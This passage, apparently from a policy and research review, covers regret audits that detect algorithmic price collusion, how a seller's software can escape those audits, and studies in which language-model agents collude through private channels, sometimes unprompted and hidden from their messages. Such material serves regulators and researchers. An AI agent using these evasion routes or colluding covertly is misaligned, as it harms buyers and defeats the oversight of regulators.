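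Nisan and Zerah showed that external regret is too weak a test for detecting collusion. Hartline and colleagues give an example with two sellers, one of which can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much. This seller charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, which is also its rival's price. No single price would have earned it more, so it has no external regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures that missed gain.

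The auditor needs three records for each period: the price, the quantity sold, and the probability that the algorithm would choose each possible price. To estimate sales at a price, the auditor divides the observed quantity by the probability of that price, which gives more weight to rarely used prices. The original version of the test works only if the algorithm sometimes tries every price. A firm can meet this condition by setting prices at random in a small share of periods.

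Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this condition. For a price the seller never tried, they assume the highest sales consistent with the data, which are the sales at the next lower price it did try. This gives the highest regret the data allow, and the seller has to show that its actual regret is lower. With enough data, a seller whose regret on this measure is at most *r* will pass with high probability, and one whose regret is at least 2*r* at every plausible cost will fail.

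With 15 prices, 95 percent confidence, an *r* of 1 percent of the highest price and a probability of at least 1 percent for each price, the formula gives about 420 billion periods as enough data to guarantee this. That is a worst-case bound, and the paper's own simulation used only a million periods. Still, the paper acknowledges that the method suits online markets with very frequent transactions better than others.

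A seller can escape detection when the regulator knows only a range of possible costs, because the regulator has to use whichever cost makes the seller look best. In the simulation, a Q-learner with a cost of 0.1 settled on a price of 0.60, when the equilibrium price was 0.50. Its estimated regret was 0.012 at its true cost, but only 0.003 if the regulator allowed for a cost of 0.3, so it would have passed a test with a threshold of 0.006. Requiring pricing software to log the costs that firms enter would help regulators narrow the range.

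### Would a shaping seller pass?

If every seller in a market has vanishing calibrated regret, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller can gain by changing its prices. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues emphasise that both sellers must meet this standard. In their model, the learner has no swap regret and would pass the audit, even though its rival has led it to charge nearly the monopoly price. The rival would fail because its regret is high.

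An audit based on external regret could miss a seller that steers a competitor's learning algorithm toward high prices. Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which one seller steers a common type of no-regret learner to high prices for a constant fraction of the time. Both sellers earn more than in any equilibrium, and neither has any external regret in the long run.

Calibrated regret can also be calculated for the shaping examples in earlier sections.

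| Market | Seller | Regret per period | As a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pricing | LOLA, facing a naive rival | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Linear pricing | Its naive rival | 0 | 0% |
| Linear pricing | Each of two LOLA sellers | 0.002 | 0.4% |
| Random prices against a no-swap-regret learner | Optimiser | 0.63 | 172% |
| Random prices against a no-swap-regret learner | Learner | About 0 | About 0% |
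| Two-price market with extortion | Extorter | 0.02 | 6% |
| Two-price market with extortion | Its rival | 0.055 | 21% |

The LOLA sellers would fail the audit in the long run because their regret never disappears, but it is so small that an auditor would struggle to see it. Profit changes little near its peak, so a seller can charge noticeably more than its best response and lose almost no profit. To be sure of failing sellers with a regret of 0.002, the auditor would have to set *r* at 0.001. If the highest price is 1, this raises the worst-case number of periods from 420 billion to 42 trillion. And if the regulator accepted that both LOLA sellers might have a cost of 0.09, an eighth of their price, their regret would be zero, even though they have captured a third of the available profit gain.

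Under extortion, the victim does worse on the audit than the leader. The victim charges a high price because the leader rewards it for doing so. But calibrated regret compares profits with the rival's prices held fixed, so it leaves out the reward and counts the high price as a mistake. Whether a victim of shaping passes therefore depends on how the leader influences it. It passes if it always plays a best response to the leader's current prices, but fails if it holds back to keep the leader cooperating.

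Hartline and colleagues would accept this result, since they regard both kinds of foresight as collusive. They also discuss policy regret, which compares an agent's profit with what it could have earned under another policy, taking into account how its rivals would have reacted to the switch. They consider algorithms that minimise policy regret problematic because these algorithms can settle on prices that are not best responses in each period. A shaping agent does something close to minimising policy regret.

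The audit evaluates one run of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. Hartline and colleagues prove that records alone can't support a broader judgment. A seller might flip a coin at the start to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one, and its records would show only the program that ran. Because the audit evaluates only the run, it can still find regret when a developer removed the shaping before release, provided the high prices persist and cost the seller enough profit in each period.

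### Agents that exchange messages

Language-model agents can also leave messages and notes. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a regret measure with a reading of the agents' messages to each other. The agents work on shared tasks, such as transferring patients between hospitals, dividing up software tickets and scheduling meetings. Every task has a known joint objective, and the researchers can calculate how much each agent contributes to it.

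In one test for collusion, researchers give two of the agents a private channel and compare the outcome with a run in which every agent uses the public one. They calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by acting differently while the others' actions stayed fixed. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret of the pair. Separately, a language model rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

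Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to maximise the pair's own reward.

| Instructions | Models whose coalition advantage rose | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Maximise the pair's reward | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models can collude without instructions to do so, often in ways that their messages don't reveal. The number of models that showed an increase under ordinary instructions is weak support for this, because about half would show some increase by chance. The case for measuring collusion in both messages and actions is stronger, because the two measures were only weakly correlated across the nineteen models, and some agents planned in their messages to collude but didn't do so.

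An auditor of sellers could borrow this combination, for example by comparing a model's private plans with its prices. Other parts of the method would be hard to apply to sellers. Nakamura and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which agents belong to the coalition, and competing sellers have no joint objective to measure regret against. Agents that shape each other only through prices also send no messages for an auditor to read.

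### Hard to detect is not impossible to detect

Detection has proven limits. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that, for one kind of coordination, a test that uses only one agent's prices or bids detects the coordination no more often than it raises false alarms, however much data it has. Hartline and colleagues proved that if a seller avoids some prices, no method can always estimate the seller's regret accurately from its records.

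Each result applies to a particular test or set of records. Xu and colleagues reject the general claim that collusion can't be detected, and tests that compare pairs of agents do detect the coordination they describe. None of these proofs concerns opponent shaping.

A regulator who sees only the settled price can't distinguish between the three linear markets with a price of 0.727. One who could also inspect the firms' costs would recognise the competitive market. One who could make the sellers experiment independently would see prices fall to 0.667 in the market with correlated experiments, but not in the LOLA market. More access therefore makes detection possible, though still difficult. The hardest case is probably a pair of in-context shapers from different firms that have never exchanged a message and whose developers did nothing unusual in training. A regulator with the frozen models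 could still test each one against rivals that learn.

### Removing threats, changing incentives and changing partners

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, try to prevent collusion by making retaliation unprofitable during training. Their method, CURB, compares how an agent behaves after its rival has cooperated with how it behaves after its rival has defected. It then subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

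$$r_j^{\text{shaped}} = r_j - \lambda\left\|\pi_j(\cdot\mid\text{defected})-\pi_j(\cdot\mid\text{cooperated})\right\|_{TV}$$

The total variation distance on the right is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both cases and 1 if its behaviour in one case never overlaps with its behaviour in the other. λ sets the size of the penalty. Sivachandran and Paleja proved that with two players and a large enough λ, learning can't settle on an equilibrium that depends on threats of punishment. In their experiments, CURB substantially reduced collusion between Q-learners in both price and quantity markets, and it also worked for Q-learners with neural networks in the price market.

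The argument for CURB assumes that colluding Q-learners punish each other, which the October audit disputes. CURB may still help if high prices depend on agents reacting to each other in some other way. But it can't affect LOLA sellers that each post a single price, because they don't react to past prices. The random-pricing optimiser of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues would be unaffected for the same reason. The penalty could also discourage healthy competition, since a seller that matches its rival's price cut is also reacting to a "defection".

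According to Hartline and colleagues, Chassang and Ortner propose *pricing wrappers*, monitoring programs attached to each firm's pricing algorithm so that the combination satisfies a no-regret condition. If the condition were strict enough and every seller complied, a shaping agent could no longer pass up profitable price cuts.

A regulator or marketplace could also change the agents' incentives while they operate, without modifying the agents themselves. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI* on language models that chose how much of several goods to produce. Such models tend to collude by dividing the goods between them. The researchers published a *governance graph*, a document listing the market's permitted states, the penalties for leaving them and the ways to regain good standing. One program checked public market outcomes for evidence of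 coordination, and another imposed and logged the listed penalties.

Researchers compared the governance graph with no rules and with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, running each version 90 times. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules and 5.6 percent with the governance graph. The written ban produced no reliable improvement, which suggests that firms can't rely on a prompt instruction alone to comply. However, the governance graph depends on detecting coordination from market outcomes, and two sellers who both charge slightly too much leave a less obvious pattern than agents dividing up goods.

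The October audit suggests breaking up pairs of colluding agents. Introducing a new entrant or retraining one firm's software would destroy the coordination between frozen Q-learners, and agents that kept learning would need a long time to rebuild it. This remedy would probably work less well on agents trained against many different rivals, or on language models like Cahyono's, which often resumed colluding after a change of partner. Regulators also have few ways to make firms change competitors, so in practice the remedy may simply be to make entry easier.

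### High prices without an agreement

Hartline and colleagues explain that US courts now generally require evidence of an agreement before they hold firms liable under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price-fixing. In 1993, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Courts can infer a conspiracy from parallel prices if there is also evidence that the firms did not act independently.

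Part of the reason is that courts can't find a workable remedy. In a 1988 case, Judge Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set its prices without regard to how its competitors would probably react. The question has no good answer for human managers, but a developer can delete the shaping term from a LOLA seller. This is an argument for treating software differently, but only for methods that have such a term.

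European Union law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms, but firms may adapt intelligently to their competitors' conduct. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the Court of Justice held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation. Mutual adaptation between two learning agents would seem to be such an explanation.

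Recent American lawsuits and laws have focused on shared pricing software. The Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco banned such rent-setting tools the same year, and New York State followed with a law that took effect in December 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. It also makes state antitrust claims easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action.

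These measures matter for opponent shaping because copies of the same product are the agents most likely to cooperate. However, they do not prohibit high prices that result from two firms' separate algorithms adapting to each other. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) argues for adding statistical tests on data from algorithms in use, legal protection for algorithms that pass, and closer scrutiny of shared suppliers.

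Such tests could become law in two ways. A *per se* rule makes failing the test illegal in itself, while the *rule of reason* requires a court to weigh the effects in context. Hartline and colleagues favour a per se rule for their audit because firms can easily obtain software that passes. But they would use the rule of reason to decide which costs are plausible, because that is where the audit has a loophole.

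### The cost to useful cooperation

Rules against shaping could also prevent cooperation that people want, such as the cost-sharing that Advantage Alignment produced among simulated companies. Idowu and colleagues, cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, list how to distinguish harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem in preventing collusion between AI agents.

Sivachandran and Paleja define collusion as harming a third party, but the penalty in CURB doesn't measure harm. It would penalise tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma as much as in a cartel. Agents that negotiate, share a resource or divide up work often need to be able to respond to bad behaviour, and would be open to exploitation if they couldn't.

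A ban on shaping could hurt buyers in markets where sellers choose quantities, because LOLA lowers prices there. It therefore makes more sense to base rules on where an algorithm is used than on which algorithm it is. A regret audit for firms that sell to the public would leave shaping available for climate agreements or shared infrastructure, where the people affected want the agents to cooperate. The audit would still produce some false alarms, because a seller that prices badly also has regret. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their view, a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use software that doesn't optimise. That seems too harsh for a small shop with a crude pricing rule and little data, and a regulator could reasonably start with large sellers and the suppliers of widely used pricing software.
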